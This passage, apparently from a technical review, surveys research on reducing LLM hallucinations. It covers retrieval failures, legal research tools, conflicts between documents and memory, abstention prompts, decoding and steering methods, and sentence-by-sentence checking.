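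They also suggest why models get details wrong more often than names. Paper titles and the names of software functions appear all over the web, while a paper's exact findings or a function's exact behaviour may appear only in the full text, so a model learns the names well and the details poorly. The programming results fit this explanation, since calls to functions that don't exist, or with made-up settings, outnumbered attempts to install or import invented packages.

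The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with their shared labels on 97% of references but only 87.9% of content. SAFE agreed on 81.8% of content, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. If the judge were equally likely to mislabel supported and unsupported content, the true share of unsupported claims for Claude with search would be about 23% instead of the measured 29.5%, while GPT's would stay at about 52%. The sample is too small for a firm correction, but Claude's true rate could be several points lower than measured.

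Retrieval can fix part of this failure if it delivers the full text instead of an extract. A later check can catch more of it by comparing each claim with the page it cites, as CaLM does with a second model. HalluHard's judge also makes this comparison, and its errors show how hard it is even with the full text. Stronger models had lower rates without search, but the grounding scores for the two Gemini models are a reason not to rely on the next model to solve the problem.

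### More reasoning effort

A model that thinks for longer might be more likely to notice that a source doesn't support its claim. Fan and colleagues varied reasoning effort on the legal questions, without search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not reported |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on helped GPT a great deal, mostly at the first step, but medium effort did worse than low. Claude's rate hardly changed. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one across the four subjects (76.8% against 75.8%). Gekhman's and Zhao's groups found much the same pattern for recall.

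Longer thinking also produces longer answers. Claude cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, and the number of claims the judge could extract rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The hallucination rate stayed nearly the same, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to about 650, even though the researchers took at most five claims from each answer. A user who reads the whole answer sees more errors, along with more supported claims.

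On legal questions, increasing reasoning effort lowered GPT's hallucination rate more than adding search did. The rate was 25.7% at high effort without search and 35.6% at the default effort with search. Fan and colleagues did not test high effort and search together. Applying known rules carefully helps in answering the legal questions, so this comparison may not hold for medicine or research, where search lowered the rates much more.

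### Errors that carry over from turn to turn

Evidence supplied for one question doesn't correct what the model wrote earlier in the conversation. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The model processes the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later. An invented case or paper stays in the prompt alongside any real documents, and the model may treat it as another source.

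In programming conversations, by contrast, models hallucinated less in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing a single function, which leaves less for the model to make up.

A system could remove the false reference from the conversation by checking each answer and deleting or correcting bad citations before the next question, whereas more searching in later turns would leave it there. HalluHard didn't test this, but it follows from the way the errors spread.

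### Documents that look relevant but lack the answer

A search engine nearly always returns something. Suppose the top result for the lighthouse question is a page titled "Carrow Point lighthouse: history and visiting hours", which describes the tower and its keepers but doesn't give the opening year. The model should report that the page doesn't answer the question, or search again. Instead, it may write "1902", an uncertain guess from its training, and cite the page.

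Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, measured how often this goes wrong. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. After finding that a Gemini model's labels matched human judgement on 93% of a test sample, they used it to label thousands of examples. They then compared the answers models gave when the text was sufficient with those they gave when it was insufficient.

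Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, then among the strongest models, did well when the supplied text contained enough information to answer the question. When it didn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often declined or made errors even with sufficient text. Gemma, a small open model, mostly declined to answer when it had no documents, and gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions. With insufficient documents, it answered 66.1% wrongly. The related text seems to have increased its confidence enough that it guessed instead of declining.

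In the formula above, this is a large *w*₂, and it can cancel the benefit of retrieval. Even if Gemma made no errors with sufficient text, retrieval would have to succeed on about 85% of questions before Gemma's wrong answers fell below the 10.2% it had with no documents. That calculation leaves out the right answers that retrieval adds, which may be worth some extra errors. It also applies one average to all questions, although those with insufficient text are probably harder.

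Joren and colleagues found that models often answer correctly even when the supplied text is insufficient, for instance because the text answers one half of a two-part question and the model learned the other half in training. A system that declined every time the text was insufficient would lose these correct answers. They therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to predict whether an answer would be right, and had the system decline when the prediction was low. The share of correct answers among those given rose by 2–10%. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require retraining the model.

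Current models handle at least the simpler version of this problem better. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani gave models very long texts and asked 204 questions about a metric that the target document didn't contain. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided making up an answer 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, and the open model Kimi K2.6 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below them at 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable. The spread suggests that declining to answer is a separate skill that developers can train and that general ability doesn't guarantee.

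The test is also easier than real retrieval because the missing metric is entirely absent, whereas real search results often contain a near match, such as the right figure for the wrong year. Fan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer when the item was invented, but guessed more, and more often wrongly, when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves enough trace in the training data to make an answer seem possible, but not enough to get it right. A partly relevant document may have a similar effect.

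All three remedies have some support. Better retrieval reduces the number of questions for which the retrieved text is insufficient, and newer models are better at noticing when information is missing. Joren's group directly tested the third remedy, a check between retrieval and answer that can make the system decline to answer or, if the model controls the search, search again.

### Legal research tools

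Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy RAG systems, partly because courts had punished some of them for citing cases that chatbots had invented. Some providers advertised their products as free of such errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* by putting about 200 legal questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. They classed refusals and answers without a valid source as incomplete.

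The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Retrieval therefore helped, though far less than the advertising implied. The incomplete answers change the ranking considerably:

- Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Of the answers in which it committed itself, about 21% were hallucinations.
- Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%, or 44% of its committed answers. GPT-4, with 49% accurate, comes to 47% on the same measure.
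- Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. At least 42% of the rest were therefore hallucinations.

Two products with the same headline rate differed twofold in how far a lawyer could rely on the answers they gave.

The errors came from several stages of the process. The search sometimes returned cases that shared words with the question but concerned a different legal issue, or cases on the right issue that no longer applied. When asked about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI accurately described the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Comparing the answer with the cited case would not have caught the error. In other answers, the tool had a suitable document but reasoned badly from it, or it accepted a false premise in the question.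 When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI did not point out that she had joined the majority.

These errors need different remedies. Reliance on overruled cases requires better retrieval, with an index that records each document's court, date and current status. Bad reasoning requires a stronger model. When a question contains a false premise, the system needs to check the question itself, because a search for Ginsburg's dissent will tend to return pages about her dissents in other cases.

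The commercial tools have changed since that study, so its rates are a poor guide to today's products, but the underlying difficulty remains. Fan and colleagues took most of HalluHard's legal questions from Magesh's set, and newer general models with web search still had hallucination rates of 33% and 36% on them. These are percentages of claims, while the older rates are percentages of answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

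### When the document and the model disagree

Retrieval is most useful when it corrects the model, which requires the model to follow the retrieved document over what it learned in training. But a model that always follows the document will also repeat the document's errors.

Early question-answering systems often relied too much on memorized answers. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and asked the original question. The systems frequently gave the memorized answer instead of the one in the passage. Training them on such altered passages made them rely more on the text.

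Later models tend to make the opposite mistake. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six leading models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, then supplied a document in which they had changed the answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. Models that had first answered correctly switched to the document's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to switch when the altered value was far from the truth, and more likely when they had been less confident in their original answer.

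Both tendencies are sensible, but the first lets some dangerous errors through. A model will probably reject a dose that is a hundred times too high but accept one that is 50% too high, and human readers are also less likely to notice the smaller error.

No fixed rule for such conflicts is always right. Suppose the document is correct with probability *d* and the model's memory with probability *m*, independently of each other. In a disagreement,

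odds that the document is right and memory wrong, rather than the reverse = *d*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *d*)].

For an obscure fact, with *d* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.6, the odds are about 13 to 1 in favour of the document. For a fact that almost every text repeats, with *m* = 0.98, and a less reliable page, with *d* = 0.9, the odds are more than 5 to 1 in favour of memory. A good system would therefore weigh the quality of the source against the model's confidence. Wu's group showed that even simply comparing the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document could improve accuracy. Decoding methods that make the model follow the document more closely help only when the document is right.

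The conflict also makes success harder to measure. A model would lose points on a grounding test such as the one in FACTS for correcting a document's error from memory. A hospital that wants summaries of its own guidelines may prefer a model that sticks to the document, but someone asking about a drug needs the correct dose even if the document gives the wrong one.

Supplied evidence can be false even when it conflicts with nothing in the model's memory and the page looks normal. Willison (2025) drew attention to a case in which an AI search tool's first answers were wrong because they accurately summarised misinformation on the web. HalluHard could count such answers as supported, since a real page contained the claim. A model better at reading sources would not have helped, because the tool had not misread them. Repeating the same search might have found more copies of the falsehood. The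 suggested remedy was to give the model a different follow-up task, such as listing the evidence for and against the claim or finding the latest information on it. This combines a later check with better retrieval, but it depends on a person or some part of the system having a reason to doubt the first answer.

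## Can prompts, decoding or internal steering prevent hallucinations?

Steering prevents many hallucinations, but mostly by making the model decline to answer, often including questions it would have answered correctly. Some methods can also bring out facts that the model has learned but wouldn't otherwise state, but none can supply a fact that is missing from both the model and the prompt. The methods differ in the access they need. Anyone can change a prompt, but changing how a model picks tokens requires its scores for the possible next tokens. Editing its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, requires direct control of the running model.

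### Telling the model to admit uncertainty

The simplest instruction is a line like the one in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026): "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'." In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many right answers models withhold when given such a line. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model declined to answer, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer.

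The I-CALM prompt asks the model for its confidence, lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and gives a scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 only when *p* is above 0.7. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions, calculated from the reported rates.

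| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| "I don't know" instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Cut-off on the model's stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

The "I don't know" instruction stopped 88% of the wrong answers but also withheld 53% of the right ones. I-CALM stopped 64% and withheld 19%. Compared with the plain question, I-CALM loses about 9 right answers to avoid 32 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. The "I don't know" instruction loses another 14 right answers to avoid another 14 wrong ones, so it is better than I-CALM only if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right one does good.

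GPT-5 mini did not follow the payoff rule exactly. Only about 64% of its answers were right, but more than 70% would have been if it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%. A simple cut-off that shows only the answers with the highest stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM for this model, but I-CALM did better on average across the three models tested.

The same instruction can affect models very differently. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%, and the instruction prevented fewer than half of its errors.

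Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half, so some models may not need an instruction to be cautious.

Models that are given an option to abstain don't always use it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from clinical multiple-choice questions and included an "insufficient information" option. GPT-4o chose that option more often than the other models tested, but only 38% of the time, and GPT-5 hallucinated on 81% of the questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that adding an option to abstain affected models' behaviour on medical questions more than altering the questions did. The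 option is therefore worth including, but models still make many errors when they have it.

### Rewriting unclear questions

Some wrong answers result from badly written questions. "Tell me about transformers" could refer to a type of neural network or a film series, and a misspelled technical term may cause the model to answer about the wrong subject. Two papers from the same group describe using small language models to fix questions before the main model receives them.

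In *CPR* (Shim, Ju and colleagues, 2025), the small model corrects the question's grammar, rephrases it and adds short descriptions of its subject. *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Shim, Ju and colleagues, 2025) divides the repair into stages for punctuation, spelling and meaning, and adds descriptions only if the question still needs them.

Both papers report large gains, but neither measures accuracy against known answers. In the CPR experiment, GPT-3 rated each answer on a "hallucination index" from 0 (accurate) to 1 (fabricated). On 8,000 badly formed questions, the average fell from 0.51 to 0.13 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.16 to 0.04 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3 may miss errors that it would make itself and may rate a fluent answer above a true one. Some entries in the results are exactly zero where data seem to be missing.

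The judge in the multi-stage experiment was GPT-3.5-turbo, but three of the four question sets come with reference answers, so Shim and colleagues could have reported how many answers were right. Their baselines are also inconsistent. In one table, unrefined questions have an index of 0.81 and refined ones 0.25 to 0.50. In another, deliberately damaged questions have an index of 0.25 to 0.48, but it is unclear whether these had already been refined. If they had not, refinement made almost no difference.

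The added descriptions can also introduce errors, because the small model writes them from memory and can hallucinate. Both systems rank the descriptions by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, but a common misconception can also be very predictable. Correcting spelling and resolving ambiguity may well help, but these two experiments don't show how many factual errors that prevents.

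### Contrasting answers with and without a document

A model can receive the right document and still answer from memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding to make the document count for more. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. These raw scores, called logits, determine the tokens' probabilities. The method combines them as

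new score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document,

and then converts the new scores to probabilities. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a higher α favours tokens that the document made more likely.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a document states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an older LLaMA model still answers that it has won two. Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only possible tokens, with the invented probabilities in the first two rows below. The new odds of "Three" are its odds with the document, raised to the power 1 + α, divided by its odds without the document, raised to the power α. At α = 1, the new odds are (40/60)² / (10/90) = 4, or a probability of 80%.

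| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 90% | 10% |
| With the document | 60% | 40% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 20% | 80% |

Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA 30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, the test with altered passages that Longpre's group built. A higher score there means the model repeated more of the passages' false statements, so it was more faithful to the passages but less factual. With the original documents, the score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, which is better evidence that the method can reduce factual errors. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, the method can make the model more likely to give that date.

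The method can also cause errors when the document is accurate. Suppose that, in the example above, "Two" is correct and the document mentions the number three for some other reason. Ordinary decoding that picks the most likely token would still answer "Two", but context-aware decoding would switch to "Three". Tao and Agrawal (2026) describe a real case in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, in which a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon, both from memory and when given a passage that named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

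Tao and Agrawal's method decides at each token how to use the model's scores with and without the document. If the two sets of scores largely agree and the model is confident without the document, the method uses the scores without it. Otherwise, it uses the scores with the document if they are decisive, and a contrast between the two sets if they aren't. The method used the contrast for only 1–2% of tokens, and removing it barely changed the results in a small test.

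On selected questions, this method beat context-aware decoding by 26 to 42 percentage points, but the model had already answered two thirds of them correctly and confidently. The gate is designed to protect such answers, and the researchers had tuned it on questions of this kind. A less selective test used 100 questions with misleading passages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50 correctly without the passages, 29 with them, and 31 with both the passages and the method, so the method recovered little of the loss.

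When given misleading passages, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 also missed questions that they otherwise got right. Tao and Agrawal could not test any of these decoding methods on these models because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary scores.

### Contrasting a model's layers

DoLa uses a similar contrast without a document. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the output of an early layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed that the model's predictions for names and dates often keep changing in the later layers, while those for easy words settle sooner. They reasoned that a token whose probability rises late may reflect a fact the model has just retrieved.

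For each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's and scores each candidate by

log(final-layer probability / early-layer probability).

The method considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the final layer's most probable token, so that a very unlikely token can't be chosen just because its probability rose by a large factor. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. The early layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 5%, and the final layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 40%. Dividing each final probability by the early one gives 1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia. Scaled to sum to 1, these give Olympia a probability of 8/9, or 89%. But a late rise can also occur because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake, as Huang notes.

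Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. Declining to comment counts as truthful on this test, so they also measured how often answers were informative.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4% | 26.9% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA 7B with DoLa | 42.1% | 40.8% | 0.6% |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
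| LLaMA 33B with DoLa | 56.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |

The smaller model gave more truthful answers without declining more often, so DoLa seemed to bring out knowledge. The larger model gave more answers that were both true and useful, but also more false ones, because it declined far less often. On FACTOR, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy in longer passages, DoLa improved the scores of four LLaMA models by only 0.2 to 3.7 points. All these models date from 2023, and newer training may have changed how models use their layers and when they decline.

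### Shifting activations towards truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited activations directly. They worked with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as follows:

1. They ran true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions through the model and recorded each head's activations.
2. They trained a simple classifier on each head to separate true answers from false ones. The best classifier was right 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
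3. They chose the heads with the most accurate classifiers, 48 in the main set-up, and found the direction from the average false activation to the average true one.
4. While the model wrote, they shifted each chosen head's output in that direction at every token.

The shift is ασθ, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it and α sets the strength. A strong shift makes the model more truthful partly by making it answer "I have no comment". For the chat model Vicuna, the share of truthful answers rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. The informative shares are calculated from the combined scores for truthfulness and informativeness.

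When each method could use only 5% of the questions, LLaMA 7B scored higher on the combined measure with worked examples in its prompt (49.5%) than with the intervention (43.5%). Using both raised the score only to 51.4%.

The intervention also helped slightly on other questions. When the model had to choose between a right answer and a plausible false one, its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. However, choosing between two options is easier than producing an answer.

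*Detection Without Correction* (2026) later tested steering on seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, using directions that a classifier had linked to hallucination. None of the six strengths tried on each model corrected any hallucinated answers. The study edited only one layer at one position, a cruder intervention than Li's, but its result shows that a signal can accompany an error without providing a way to correct it.

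Steering can also damage other abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one honesty-steering method cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 points. The method was meant to change activations only when they suggested dishonesty, but it also altered ordinary text. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three open models and finds widespread side effects. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect of one behaviour on another, so developers can't rule out side effects by choosing directions that look unrelated.

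Developers can also train the effect of steering into the model, so that it needs no steering when it runs. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* by training part of a single layer, and they report about 30–40% less hallucination on short questions. They describe the problem as models answering wrongly "instead of admitting ignorance", so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean more right answers.

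### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside models that may help decide whether to answer or decline. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

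Some features were active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and others almost only on unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

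The researchers found that the unknown-name feature works partly by reducing the attention that later heads pay to the name, including heads that normally retrieve facts about it. This may explain some confident errors, since a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. A separate feature linked to uncertainty predicted wrong answers before the model wrote them, with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

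As the earlier example of Elsa Marling shows, none of these signals can supply a fact that the model never learned. A change to the model's layers or activations might bring out 1904, the opening year that it recalled unreliably. But the model never learned that she was born in Swansea. If it were asked for her birthplace, strengthening the unknown-name feature could make it decline to answer, and strengthening the known-name feature could make it guess a town.

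### Blocking answers with weak support

Abstention gates need only the model's text. The one that Hintsanen tested, introduced earlier, calculates

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

and blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. *A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree, *P* is the overlap with the answer to a rephrased question, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

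Hintsanen used the same 50-item test to compare the gate with the instruction to abstain. Only 10 items had a clear answer in the supplied text. The table shows the net reduction in wrong answers, calculated from the reported rates, and the number of right answers withheld.

| Model | Method | Wrong answers prevented | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 15 of 15 | 1 of 10 |
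| GPT-4o | Gate | 6 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 15 of 15 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Instruction | 22 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Gate | 13 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Both | 23 of 25 | 0 of 10 |

The instruction alone prevented every wrong answer from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the results for those models don't support Hintsanen's conclusion that nearly eliminating hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. The gate helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, by one item.

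The gate often failed when two supplied sources disagreed. GPT-4o tended to follow one source consistently, so its answers agreed with one another and with part of the text. The lowest values reported for such cases were *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26. Together they give *S* = 0.54, just low enough to pass.

With only 10 answerable items, the test gives little evidence of how many right answers a gate would withhold in practice. Under the formula, the number could be high when a model answers from memory. Without a document, *C* is always 0, so *A* and *P* must total at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. Three right answers that agree perfectly would still fail if the reply to the rephrased question shared less than 35% of its wording with the original. In a test of 100 TruthfulQA questions without documents, the gate blocked 98–100% of the answers, but Hintsanen counted all answers as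 hallucinations, including true ones.

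## What is gained by checking while the text is being written?

Checking during writing can stop one error from causing others. A language model's next sentence depends on the text so far, including any mistakes in it. Suppose a model writes that Elsa Marling was born in Bristol, and then that she grew up near the city's docks. A corrector working on the finished draft may change Bristol to Swansea but leave the mention of the docks. If it fixes the first sentence before the model writes the second, the model may never mention the docks. Experiments confirm that errors spread this way, although reasoning weakens the effect. Systems that search while they write have also shown large gains, but much of that seems to come from better searches. It is unclear how much early correction adds.

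### How errors snowball

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Over 95% of the time, the models began their answer with "yes" or "no" and explained it afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly said no.

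In new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could therefore have avoided many of these second errors. The rates may be somewhat high, because the right answer was always "no", which favors a model that tends to answer "no".

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before they answered. They got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on prime-number questions and 30% on flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed error, because a mistake early in the reasoning affected the later steps.

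### Does reasoning stop the snowball?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect directly by planting errors in a conversation. At each turn, the model had to look up a number in a supplied list and add it to a running total. Its accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers replaced more of its earlier totals with wrong ones. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect with a correct history but still got worse with a faulty one.

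Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those totals. This is encouraging, but the prompt contained all the numbers needed to redo the sum. A model writing from memory has to recall the fact again and may get it wrong again.

Mistakes inside the reasoning are harder to escape. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. When a model's final answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if the error was factual, turned it into a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinations. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the surrounding reasoning, but unreliable recall could explain some of these cases, since a model that gets a fact right half the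 time will often succeed on a second attempt.

They also tried to prevent hallucinations through training, by rewarding reasoning steps that agreed with the model's other attempts. A model trained this way scored 52.4 on HaluEval, a hallucination test, compared with 51.1 for the same training without the extra reward.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted wrong solutions into the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models as they worked on maths, science and coding problems. Accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch.

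This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models have little or no self-correction blind spot. The blind spot only compares how well a model corrects its own errors with how well it corrects a user's, so it can be close to zero when the model is poor at both. On one set of maths problems, Tsui found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer 48.9% of the time when the error was its own and 49.1% when it was the user's. The blind spot was 0.5%, yet the model failed on more than half the problems.

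Snowballing therefore remains a reason to correct errors early, even in models that reason. In HalluHard's conversations, false references from the first answer reappeared in later ones, which also supports early correction.

The possible gain from checking during writing depends on how much an earlier error raises the risk of later ones. Suppose a model gets 20% of sentences wrong when the text so far is correct, and 50% once it contains an error. A five-sentence passage will then have about 1.5 wrong sentences on average. Repairing half of them afterwards leaves about 0.75. Trying to repair each wrong sentence before the next is written, with the same 50% success rate, leaves about 0.64, because fewer errors remain to influence later sentences. Most of the reduction in this example comes from repairing errors at all, and only a small part from repairing them early.

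### Checking one sentence at a time

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, built a system that checks each sentence before the model writes the next:

1. The model writes a sentence and lists its key concepts, such as names, dates and places.
2. The system scores each concept by the probability of its least likely token.
3. For each low-scoring concept, the model writes a yes/no question, such as "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
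4. The system searches the web, and the model answers the question from the results.
5. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model repairs it using the search results.
6. The model continues from the repaired text.

The second step uses the lowest probability because an average can hide uncertainty. If a model gives "Joe" a probability of 30% and then "Biden" 99%, the average is about 65%, even though the choice of president was very uncertain. The surname was easy to predict once the model had written "Joe".

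Varshney and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write about 150 topics and judged the first five sentences on each. Their system detected about 88% of hallucinations and repaired 57.6% of those it detected. It cut the hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%. They also report that false alarms did not lead to new hallucinations.

Multiplying detection recall by repair success gives a recovery rate of about 51%, which would lower the hallucination rate only to about 23%. The full system's rate was nine points lower. Cleaner context may explain the difference, but the researchers tested detection and repair separately from the full system, so there could be other causes.

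They also found that a sentence was more likely to be false when an earlier one was false. This is weaker evidence of snowballing than Sinha's experiment, because a model writing about an obscure subject will make many errors even if none causes another. The fall from 47.5% to 14.5% also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the comparison was with a model that had no search or checking.

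### Using the next sentence as a search query

FLARE, introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), also works sentence by sentence, but uses the draft sentence mainly to decide what to look up. The model drafts its next sentence without new documents. If every token is probable enough, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it searches for relevant documents, and the model writes the sentence again with those documents in its prompt.

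FLARE keeps possible errors out of the search by removing uncertain words from the query or turning them into a question. For example, if the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania but has low confidence in the university's name, the query becomes "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

The largest gain came on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that each require two facts. To answer "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a system must first find out who the founder was. A single search using the original question may find the founder but miss the page about the death. The table shows the share of text-davinci-003's answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

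| When the system searches | Query | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 28.2% |
| Once, at the start | The user's question | 39.4% |
| Before every sentence | The previous sentence | 39.0% |
| Before every sentence | A draft of the next sentence | 48.8% |
| When the next sentence looks uncertain (FLARE) | The draft, without its uncertain words | 51.0% |

FLARE scored 11.6 points higher than searching once. Searching before every sentence was no better than searching once when the query was the previous sentence, but using a draft of the next sentence as the query added almost ten points, because the draft showed what the model needed to look up.

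Searching at the right time can also keep the search itself from making answers worse. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, one search at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while searching during writing with FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy fell when FLARE ran searches for more than about half of the sentences, perhaps because irrelevant documents disrupted reasoning that was already sound.

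On other tasks the gain was small or absent. FLARE beat a single search by 1.3 points on ambiguous questions that needed long answers. With at most 500 questions, that difference could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on short dialogue replies or open-ended explanations.

Both FLARE and Varshney's system treat low token probabilities as a sign of possible error, so they can miss a misconception that the model generates with high probability. If a model doesn't provide these probabilities, Varshney's system can check every concept, or a selection of them, but this requires more searches.

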